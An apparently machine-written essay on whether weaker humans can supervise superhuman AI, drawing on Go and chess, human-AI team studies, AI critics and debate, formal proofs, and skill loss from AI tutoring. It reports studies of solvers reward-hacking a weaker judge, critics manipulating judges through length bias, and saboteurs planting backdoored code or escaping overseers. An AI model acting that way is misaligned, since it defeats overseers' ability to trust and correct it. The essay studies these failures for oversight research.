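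Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its training games from positions of this kind, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent as players online found new versions. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the resulting networks by training new attackers, which beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 and another from May 2024. A human expert could again copy the attacks. One attacker exploited a different flaw, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. It won 91% of its games against the 2023 network when KataGo's search was short, but worked less well when the search was longer.

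By August 2026, Morse considered the most obvious versions of the ring weakness "sort of patched" and expected anyone who tried them to fail. He cites no test, and the 2024 results are a reason to be careful about such claims. He also expects KataGo to have many other blind spots. The ring weakness became famous because it was easy for people to understand, and he sees no reason why the others should be easy to understand too. We therefore can't use the ring weakness to estimate what share of a superhuman system's errors people would recognise.

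This limits what a veto can do. Once someone has found an error of this sort, a modestly skilled supervisor can watch for it and stop the machine. But supervisors who wait for errors to appear in ordinary work may never see the worst ones, so someone has to search for them.

### Choosing between advisers who may be lying

Unlike KataGo, an AI that gives advice in words might try to persuade people that its advice is good, and it might be dishonest. A few chess players tried to imitate this situation in a game called deception chess. *Deception chess*, LordWilmgaddark's call for players on Chess.com, explains the rules. An inexperienced player faces a medium-strength engine and gets advice from three stronger players, two of whom are trying to make the player lose. The player chooses every move without knowing which adviser is honest.

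The first player won with his advisers' help. He was very roughly 700 rating points weaker than they were, by the organiser's estimate, and about 400 weaker than the engine. The Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 2% against an adviser and 9% against the engine.

But he won without working out whom to trust. At the end he thought it 70% likely that one of the two liars was the honest adviser. The liars had mostly suggested good moves in the first half of the game to gain his confidence, which left them fewer chances to do damage. The honest adviser once recommended a queen move that would have given the engine chances, and a liar talked him out of it. Later the honest adviser suggested a sacrifice that led to an easily won ending, but everyone was too suspicious to accept it. Good advice that looks strange is hard to tell from sabotage, so a supervisor who rejects whatever looks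 strange will also reject some of the machine's best ideas.

The second player was new to chess and sometimes misunderstood the notation. His advisers could rarely discuss specific moves with him more than one or two ahead, so they argued about general strategy, and the honest one struggled to show that his ideas were better. Then a dishonest adviser suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser called it a horrible blunder, but the group was running out of time and the player took the rook at once. The capture left his queen undefended. The engine took the queen on the next move, and he lost.

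That refutation was one move long, and even a beginner could probably have followed it with another minute. The player said afterwards that he had been sure this adviser was lying, but it isn't clear when he became sure.

The organiser completed only two games. One win in two is compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, and nobody played comparison games in which the same player had no advice or only honest advice. The games are useful mainly as examples of what can go wrong. They suggest that someone with a veto needs enough time, and reasons they can check on the board, more than a talent for spotting liars. The organiser also worried that an AI would get many more chances to deceive people than these advisers had, and that one success could be enough.

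### Correspondence chess with engines

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. They can check their own ideas with a superhuman program for as long as they want, and overrule it whenever they like. Few supervisors at work will have such good conditions.

Most games in top-level correspondence chess now end in a draw. The Correspondence Chess League of America lists the draw rate for each world championship final, and *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on Chess.com, breaks down the 32nd final in more detail. Tani, the official in charge of title events at the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), gives the figures for the next two finals in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) and a 2026 report of the same name.

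| World final | Draws | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|
| 25th | 75.0% | 30 of 120 |
| 30th | 93.4% | 9 of 136 |
| 32nd, 2020–2022 | 87.5% | 17 of 136, of which one player lost 13 |
| 33rd, 2022–2025 | 92.6% | 10 of 136, all because a player died |
| 34th, from December 2024 | 100% so far | None in the 54% of games finished by August 2026 |

Excluding the games of one player who lost 13 times, 116 of the 120 games in the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship final were draws. In the 33rd final, ten players shared the title because each had drawn every game except the one against a player who died. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the draw rate in many tournaments at around 98%. Nickel is helping to test a scoring system that splits the points in a drawn game 3–1 in favour of the side that finishes with more material.

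Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he admits that one of the wins came from a clerical error. He also describes how he used to beat opponents who relied on their engines. In one game, the engines of the time favoured a line that won a pawn but led to an ending the defender could draw by setting up a blockade. Edwards saw this, found another move before the game began, and won.

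Those engines had a weakness that a hard-working human could describe and exploit. Edwards thinks that neural-network engines have removed most such chances. He believes the remaining ones lie in slow manoeuvring behind a fixed pawn structure, where a plan can take dozens of moves to work. He tried it in the final and needed 37 moves to lure one enemy pawn forward. The next stage would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which allows a draw under the rules of chess. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) still described the new ideas in his most recent games as "computer checked but human inspired".

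Nobody has won a game at the board in the last two finals. This suggests that people can no longer find important improvements on an engine's moves, since some of them should be winning if they could. The draws don't prove that the humans add nothing, however. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so two nearly perfect engines would draw whatever their owners contributed. A player who stopped an engine from making a losing mistake would also get a draw, and no engine plays in the final without a human for comparison.

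A human veto over a system this strong will probably hardly ever improve the outcome, but it can still make it worse, as the clerical error did. Chess is an extreme case, though, because it has fixed rules and engines have almost stopped losing. A person has more room to improve on a system that writes contracts or designs experiments.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Experiments outside games can compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation and corrects for small samples.

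On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The second case is the relevant one for superhuman AI, which is by definition the stronger partner. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so these results are fairly direct evidence about a human veto.

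Two tasks from one study show the difference. The researchers used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Correct answers | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

By the earlier formula, when only one of the person and the AI was right, it was the person in 31% of cases for reviews and 61% for birds. If the person and the AI made their errors independently, someone who always picked the right side of a disagreement would have scored 88% on reviews and 95% on birds. People came close to that limit on birds, but on reviews they did worse than if they had accepted every AI answer. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits the figures but remains a hypothesis.

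The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the team did not set out to show that dividing the work caused the improvement. This hints that giving a supervisor a veto over the whole answer may be a poor use of their judgement if they know more than the AI about only one part of it.

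For this newer analysis, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They describe this as a sanity check and want larger independent audits. The study's findings about how well people work with AI therefore depend on the researchers' own ability to supervise it.

Both analyses may be slightly too pessimistic. They compare the human-AI combination with whichever of the two scored higher alone in each experiment, and when those scores are close, the higher one is partly due to luck. Many participants were also crowdworkers with little training in the task. But both analyses found losses, in sets of studies that barely overlap, and this is consistent with the experiment in which radiologists did no better on average after seeing an AI's predictions.

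People can still contribute something that a stronger AI lacks. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the two made different kinds of errors that partly cancelled out. This supports giving people a vote, but not letting one doctor overrule everyone else, because then nothing would offset that doctor's mistakes.

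A veto is also meant to prevent disasters, and average accuracy is a poor measure of that because it counts every mistake equally. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and 10 are wrong. A supervisor blocks 5 of the wrong ones and about 50 (5%) of the right ones. Average accuracy falls, but the veto is still worth having if a wrong decision does more than ten times as much harm as blocking a right one. That is easily true when a wrong dose could kill a patient, but probably not when the decision is about a hotel review. If the supervisor grows suspicious and blocks 200 right decisions to stop the same 5 errors, each error has to do more than 40 times as much harm as blocking a right decision.

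## Checks that reduce the expertise a supervisor needs

A supervisor may not need to match an AI's expertise if the AI's work can be made easier to check. AI critics, debates between AI systems and machine-checked proofs are all meant to do this, much as a refutation shows a weaker chess player why a move fails. These methods differ greatly in how much the supervisor still has to know.

### AI critics

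An AI critic is a model that points out flaws in another model's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early one that OpenAI built for code. The company trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more common. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critic's comments to human ones in 63% of cases, and critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

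The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. A contractor working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the person still helped. Models have improved a lot since then, but false alarms matter more as the work under review gets better. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty programs and 10% of sound ones. If 200 of 1,000 programs are faulty, it raises 160 real alarms and 80 false ones. If a better AI writes only 20 faulty programs, the same critic raises 16 real alarms and 98 false ones. A reviewer who can't tell the real alarms from the false ones will either reject a lot of good code or start ignoring the critic.

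Newer critics often train against another AI instead of a person. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a weaker model as a stand-in for a supervisor who is less capable than the system under review. Their method at Google DeepMind works like this:

1. A model writes a solution to a maths problem.
2. The same model, now playing the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
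3. The weaker model reads everything and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. Six votes out of eight give 0.75 and 0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model to earn more in both roles.

Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy then peaked at about 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers. The judge could solve only about 66% of the problems itself, so it was usefully supervising a solver that had become more accurate than the judge.

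But training rewards the critic for convincing the judge, whether or not the criticism is true. In early runs the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw. They think such training probably produces critics that manipulate the judge by default.

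Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model, using five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, the critic made judges clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because they approved fewer wrong ones. In the other two, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. With only five pairs, this account of when a critic helps is a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the drop in judges' own checking resembles what happened to the radiologists who searched less carefully with an AI's marks on the screen.

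The knowledge a human supervisor needs depends on the kind of criticism. Anyone who can run a program can check a report that it crashes when the list is empty. Judging a claim that the design will be hard to maintain takes much of the experience that the critic was supposed to replace. It is even harder to evaluate a critic that reports nothing, since the work could be sound or both AIs could have missed the same flaw.

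### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The method rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early debate experiments, which used human judges and questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate. A year later, Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Debate then worked better than "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer that may be wrong. The debaters were skilled humans, and GPT-4 did not achieve the same result. Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results from AI debaters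 with the same hidden-text design.

Debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, according to Elasky and colleagues. Some of the early success therefore came from debaters giving the judge evidence, which helps a judge who lacks information but may not help one who lacks skill. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in consultancy, where a single AI advises the judge, judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and became less accurate as a result.

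Carro and colleagues ran the most relevant recent test, with 507 people recruited online. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. All participants chose between two statements, and those in the main condition then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

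This improves on a poor start, but guessing would give 50%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged the debates, so the 95% confidence interval for the final score is roughly 47% to 68%. Debate probably corrected some false beliefs, but it did not make laypeople reliable judges. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65%. Group discussion after the debate did not help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate produced a smaller gain of 6.9% for people judging claims about COVID-19, and that consultancy produced none.

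Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Many AI judges still scored far higher than the people did, so a company might reasonably prefer them, but somebody would then have to supervise the AI judges.

### Oversight across a 400-point gap

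Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how well oversight works as the skill gap grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape or deceive and the other tries to prevent it. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each game rises with general ability, and used them to project the overseer's chance of success against a system 400 Elo points stronger.

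| Game | The overseer's task | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses at random wins half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The last two figures are close to the 9% that a chess player rated 400 points below their opponent could expect.

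These projections already assume the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. A chain appeals to people who worry about expertise because a human would have to supervise only its weakest member. But every link must hold, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

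Three links that each hold 90% of the time give 73%, and ten give 35%.

The numbers are not very reliable. All the players were AI models from 2025 or earlier, following instructions to misbehave. In the actual code games, even the strongest saboteurs did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest inspectors, so the projected 10% may be too pessimistic. The planted flaws were also simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. The differences between games are more useful, because they show that how much a supervisor loses by being weaker depends heavily on the form of the check. In debate, a more capable judge did better, while a more capable debater gained no advantage. In the code game, extra ability helped the saboteur far more than the inspector. This was mostly because more capable saboteurs produced more sabotage that worked, and the working flaws were no harder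 to spot.

### Arguments built to hide a mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest AI debater could hide an error by splitting an easy question into many hard subclaims, so that its opponent can't find the false one even when it knows one exists. If a critic knows only that one step in a 100-step argument is wrong and has to name it, the critic will guess wrong 99 times out of 100, and the judge will think the argument has survived.

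The paper's remedy is to have the opponent estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. The opponent can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance without knowing which is false. If the steps were independent, those estimates would give the whole argument only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being true, low enough to make a judge doubt it. The first AI then picks a subclaim where it thinks the estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that the guarantees for this method hold on average rather than in every case.

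*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) addresses the common situation where a person reviews one model's answer. The person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim can pass. If that limit is one half, a false claim passes ten checks at most once in 1,024 times. The limit has to hold whatever the AI has said so far, because its answers can affect which question comes next.

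All of these methods still need a judge who can settle the last disputed point. The beginner in the deception chess games sometimes misread the notation, which no debate format would have fixed.

### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics offers a much stronger check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, too long for any referee to read. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day.

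Checking a formal proof takes no insight. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines such a proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean's kernel, the part that accepts or rejects proofs, accepts each step only if a fixed rule derives it from axioms or earlier results. The author's cleverness or dishonesty makes no difference to this check. Proofs can also draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

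The kernel can't settle some questions. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four of them in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before Alpöge's release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them for this proof.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
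| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared the statements and found that they matched |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several checkers, some by outside programmers in other languages, accepted it |

The last question matters because Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and an AI under pressure to succeed might find another bug like it. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound.

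Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors in any of the 175,187 files (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof that has about 76,000 lines and proves the same theorems. A day later it had passed Rubinstein's checks with six different kernels.

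On the day of Alpöge's release, according to Torres, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written draft of a proof of the generalised hypothesis. A specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find. Mathematicians still had to judge whether each problem was real, whereas nobody has to make that sort of judgement about a step in a Lean proof.

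### What people must still confirm

The checker guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 makes the statement false. That mistake is harmless because no proof of the statement will pass the checker. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is dangerous, because a worthless proof would then pass. This would happen if someone required *n* to be both above 3 and below 3, since no such number exists.

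Anyone competent in Lean and mathematics can catch the error about zero by reading two lines, but other statements take far more work to check. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general family. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

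A Lean file may also prove less than people assume. Of 290 OpenAI papers from October 2026 that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it.

Most people will rely on others for these checks. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. Trusting these results is still better founded than trusting the AI, because any sceptic can rerun the checks, though doing so can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a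 bigger one.

The same difficulty with statements arises in software. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns its list in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The programmer must also require that every item is still in the list, and gets no warning if they forget to.

### Work that resists such checks

Debate and critics have their best results in mathematics and programming because researchers need to know the right answer to measure whether a judge found it. Kenton and colleagues chose maths because they could verify the answers, and said that debate is most needed where nobody can, as in summarising long documents, open-ended research and weighing values against each other. Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis that their findings extend to such work. The evidence is therefore strongest for fields that already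 have other ways of checking answers.

A laboratory can check some diagnoses by examining a tissue sample to confirm whether a growth is cancer. But doctors rarely take samples from patients they consider healthy, so this test corrects false alarms much better than missed cancers. An AI critic could point to a shadow that the first reader overlooked, but the radiologist would still need to know what a harmless shadow looks like.

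Business strategy allows fewer of these checks. A supervisor can check the figures in a plan to enter a new market and confirm that its sources exist, but whether the plan is better than the alternatives depends on how customers and rivals will react. Public policy has a further problem, since people can agree on every forecast for a new road and still disagree about whether shorter journeys are worth the lost woodland. A debate between AIs could bring out that disagreement, but the judge would have to choose between values to pick a winner.

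In such work, checks can cover parts of an answer and leave the overall judgement to the supervisor. These checks are useful if they let the supervisor concentrate on that judgement. But an employer who sees a report with every figure verified may assume that somebody has verified the conclusion too.

### Expertise lost or freed

In September 2026, 25 mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. Their statement, posted by Tao (2026) as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that someone had new ideas, which others then studied and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that mass-producing answers will stop mathematicians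 from passing on ideas in this way. They add that they often give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills.

Two months later the Riemann proof gave them a clear example, because mathematicians could be certain of the theorem before anyone could explain why it is true. Rubinstein is writing a human-readable guide with help from several AI models. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and reduced the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical terms, but it did not prove any of them outright.

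In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. He argues that the standards for understanding have always changed, and that people already accept human proofs too long for any one person to absorb. He writes that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, and that this need not be a flaw. The Riemann proof was shortened by a factor of more than 200 within five days, which gives his argument some support. But cutting a proof to 76,000 lines of code doesn't mean that anyone has understood it, and the experiment in which grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas suggests that even experts learn only some of a superhuman system's concepts.

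Automated checking saves expert time. Hales reports that people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed. Anthropic's system formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using AI and Lean to verify his own papers and improve his research. But he was a trained mathematician before he had these tools, so his experience is weak evidence about students who start with them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think that a coordinated effort to formalise mathematics could greatly expand mathematical discovery, but that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

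None of these writers measured anyone's skill. Judging by their arguments alone, losing the habit of looking for errors in proofs seems tolerable in mathematics, much as programmers could stop thinking about memory once newer languages handled it reliably. AI critics haven't been shown to be that reliable, so a supervisor who loses the same habit in medicine or business has few other ways to catch errors. Even in mathematics, people must still be able to read a statement and see that it is the wrong one. Checking 5,600 lines of definitions takes far less work than proving the classification theorem, but it requires someone who knows the sporadic groups well, and mathematicians have mostly learned about those groups by proving theorems about them.

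## Training that keeps unaided skill

Even with such checks, people need training that maintains their own skill while AI does most of the work. Experiments suggest that the results of this training depend heavily on what learners must do before the AI helps. Some programmes let learners ask for the answer straight away, while others make them attempt the problem first.

### A chess course with a help button

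Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD and Hamsa and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania compared two such programmes in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). They gave 216 chess-club members a 12-week online course alongside their normal coaching. Glessmer notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the players had all trained for at least a year, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn bonuses of up to $150.

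Participants played training games against an engine set to their own level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a web page about the app, describes the help that everyone received:

1. At critical positions, an alert told the player that there was a best move to find, without showing it.
2. The player chose a move.
3. The app confirmed that this was the best move, or revealed the one the player had missed and explained why it mattered.

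The researchers gave some players, chosen at random, an extra button. They could click it at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. The two groups' training was otherwise identical.

Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that after 12 weeks, players without the button had improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. The gap was still there in follow-up tests weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The players with the button had performed better early in training, and the others caught up only gradually, so early training games were a poor guide to which programme taught more.

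Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that would have cut their gain from 64% to about 49%. This would explain a little under half of the gap, so players must also have learned less from each game. The loss came from asking for help in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Asking in very easy or very hard positions made little difference. The finding about difficulty is weaker than the main result because players chose when to click.

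The course had no randomly chosen group without AI. Club members outside the study improved less than either group in it, so even the players with the button probably benefited from the course. However, people who volunteer for extra training may be keener to begin with.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about supervision, because players received alerts when they needed to think hard, and an AI's mistakes come with no such warning. A supervisor trained this way might become good at finding what is wrong with a suspicious document without getting better at noticing which documents are suspicious.

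### Why players who knew better kept clicking

In the first week, players with the button used it about five times per game. By week 12 they used it 11 times, or once every three to four moves. They knew this was bad for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Many said using the button made training less rewarding. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would prefer in future, 40% of this group chose "no tips", the most popular answer.

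The button was optional, so it couldn't have harmed players who always stick to their long-term plans, but these players couldn't ignore it. Hamsa Bastani compares the button to a jar of cookies in the kitchen. A click solves a hard position immediately, but the player loses a little skill and won't notice for months. Using the button may also lead to more use, since a player who has learned less will find the next position harder, but the experiment didn't isolate that effect.

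Strong players over-relied on the button, as weak players did. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost much less learning, but they still learned less than similar players without the button. Employers therefore can't count on senior staff to limit their own use of AI, or on a warning about the risks to prevent overuse.

Hamsa Bastani suggests making people wait 30 seconds for help or limiting requests per session, but the experiment tested neither. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked a simulated AI for help more often when requests cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. So a delay or a limit would probably reduce use, but it is less clear whether it would improve learning, because people who struggle with puzzles may both ask for more help and do worse afterwards.

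### Hints instead of answers

A chatbot can also be available on demand without giving the answer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

The working paper, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. A teacher first reviewed a topic, then pupils practised, and finally they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, the researchers gave each class one of three kinds of help:

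- textbooks and notes only;
- "GPT Base", an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4;
- "GPT Tutor", the same model with instructions to give hints without the answer, along with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from the teachers.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% (48% higher) | 27% (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 65% (127% higher) | 32% (no clear difference) |

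The percentages in brackets compare each chatbot with textbooks. In absolute terms, GPT Base lowered the average exam score by 5.4 points out of 100. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1 to 10 points, so it is fairly certain that GPT Base did harm, but unclear how much.

Pupils did not do significantly worse on exam problems where GPT Base had made more logical errors in the matching practice problem. This suggests that its errors did not mislead them much, even though it answered only 51% of the practice problems correctly. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils mostly used it as a crutch. If so, a more accurate model wouldn't fix the problem and might make copying more tempting.

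GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not improve exam scores, so the hints prevented harm without teaching pupils more than a textbook did. Pupils with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated their exam performance.

The teachers could prepare GPT Tutor because they already knew the answers. At a company whose AI is better than its staff, the AI would have to supply the solutions as well as the hints, and nobody could easily check them.

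Other evidence suggests that the harm from unrestricted help lasts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites an experiment by Barcaui (2025) with 120 people, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The Decoder describes a study of 26,000 students, which found that homework scores rose by 18% within six months of first using AI while scores on closed-book exams fell by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. That study is weaker evidence that AI caused the changes, because it relied on students' own reports of when they started and assumed that users and non-users would otherwise have developed alike. But if it is right, most trials of AI training end too early to measure the full effect.

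### Feedback after the game

In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied more than 52,000 players on Lichess, a free chess website, who could choose whether to have an engine analyse their finished games. The study followed each player through up to 50 games against bots. Players asked for an analysis of 15% of these games.

Players analysed about 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses. In simple comparisons, each extra loss a player had analysed went with slightly better play later (0.05 points of accuracy on a 100-point scale), and each extra win with slightly worse play by the same amount. These comparisons alone don't show that people should get AI feedback on their failures and avoid it after successes.

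Riedl and Bogert don't draw that conclusion, because motivated players are more willing to study their losses and would probably improve without AI too. When the researchers corrected for this self-selection, both effects fell to zero.

The correction needs something that affects whether people use the analysis but doesn't otherwise affect how well they play. Riedl and Bogert used whether a player had ever tried the feature and how many games other people analysed that day. The first is questionable, since keen players probably discover the feature sooner. Their result therefore doesn't prove that studying losses is useless, but even the uncorrected benefit was small. Analysing 20 losses would add 1 point of accuracy, when the average was 88.

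This seems to contradict the evidence that chess computers helped Western European players in the 1970s and 1980s, but analysis may add little for people who have plenty of other ways to learn. Everyone on Lichess already had opponents, puzzles and drills, whereas the earlier players gained an opponent as well as feedback on their play.

Stronger players were more likely to seek feedback after losing, so voluntary training may widen the gap between strong and weak staff. Players who used more AI feedback also became more likely to repeat the same openings. Similarly, supervisors who all learn from one AI may come to overlook the same errors.

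### Thinking aloud to the assistant

The way people talk to an AI also predicts how well they do without it. In Li, Bianchi and colleagues' *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people solved Connect Four and Othello puzzles with a chat assistant, then similar ones alone. The assistant would give the best move to anyone who asked.

In Othello, the player with more discs at the end wins. The 111 people with AI finished the assisted puzzle with an average of 27.3 discs out of 64, compared with 21.5 for the 100 people without AI. Everyone solved the later puzzles alone, and the AI group was only 0.25 discs ahead on them, which could easily be chance. Yet the AI group rated their own success on these later puzzles significantly higher than the comparison group did.

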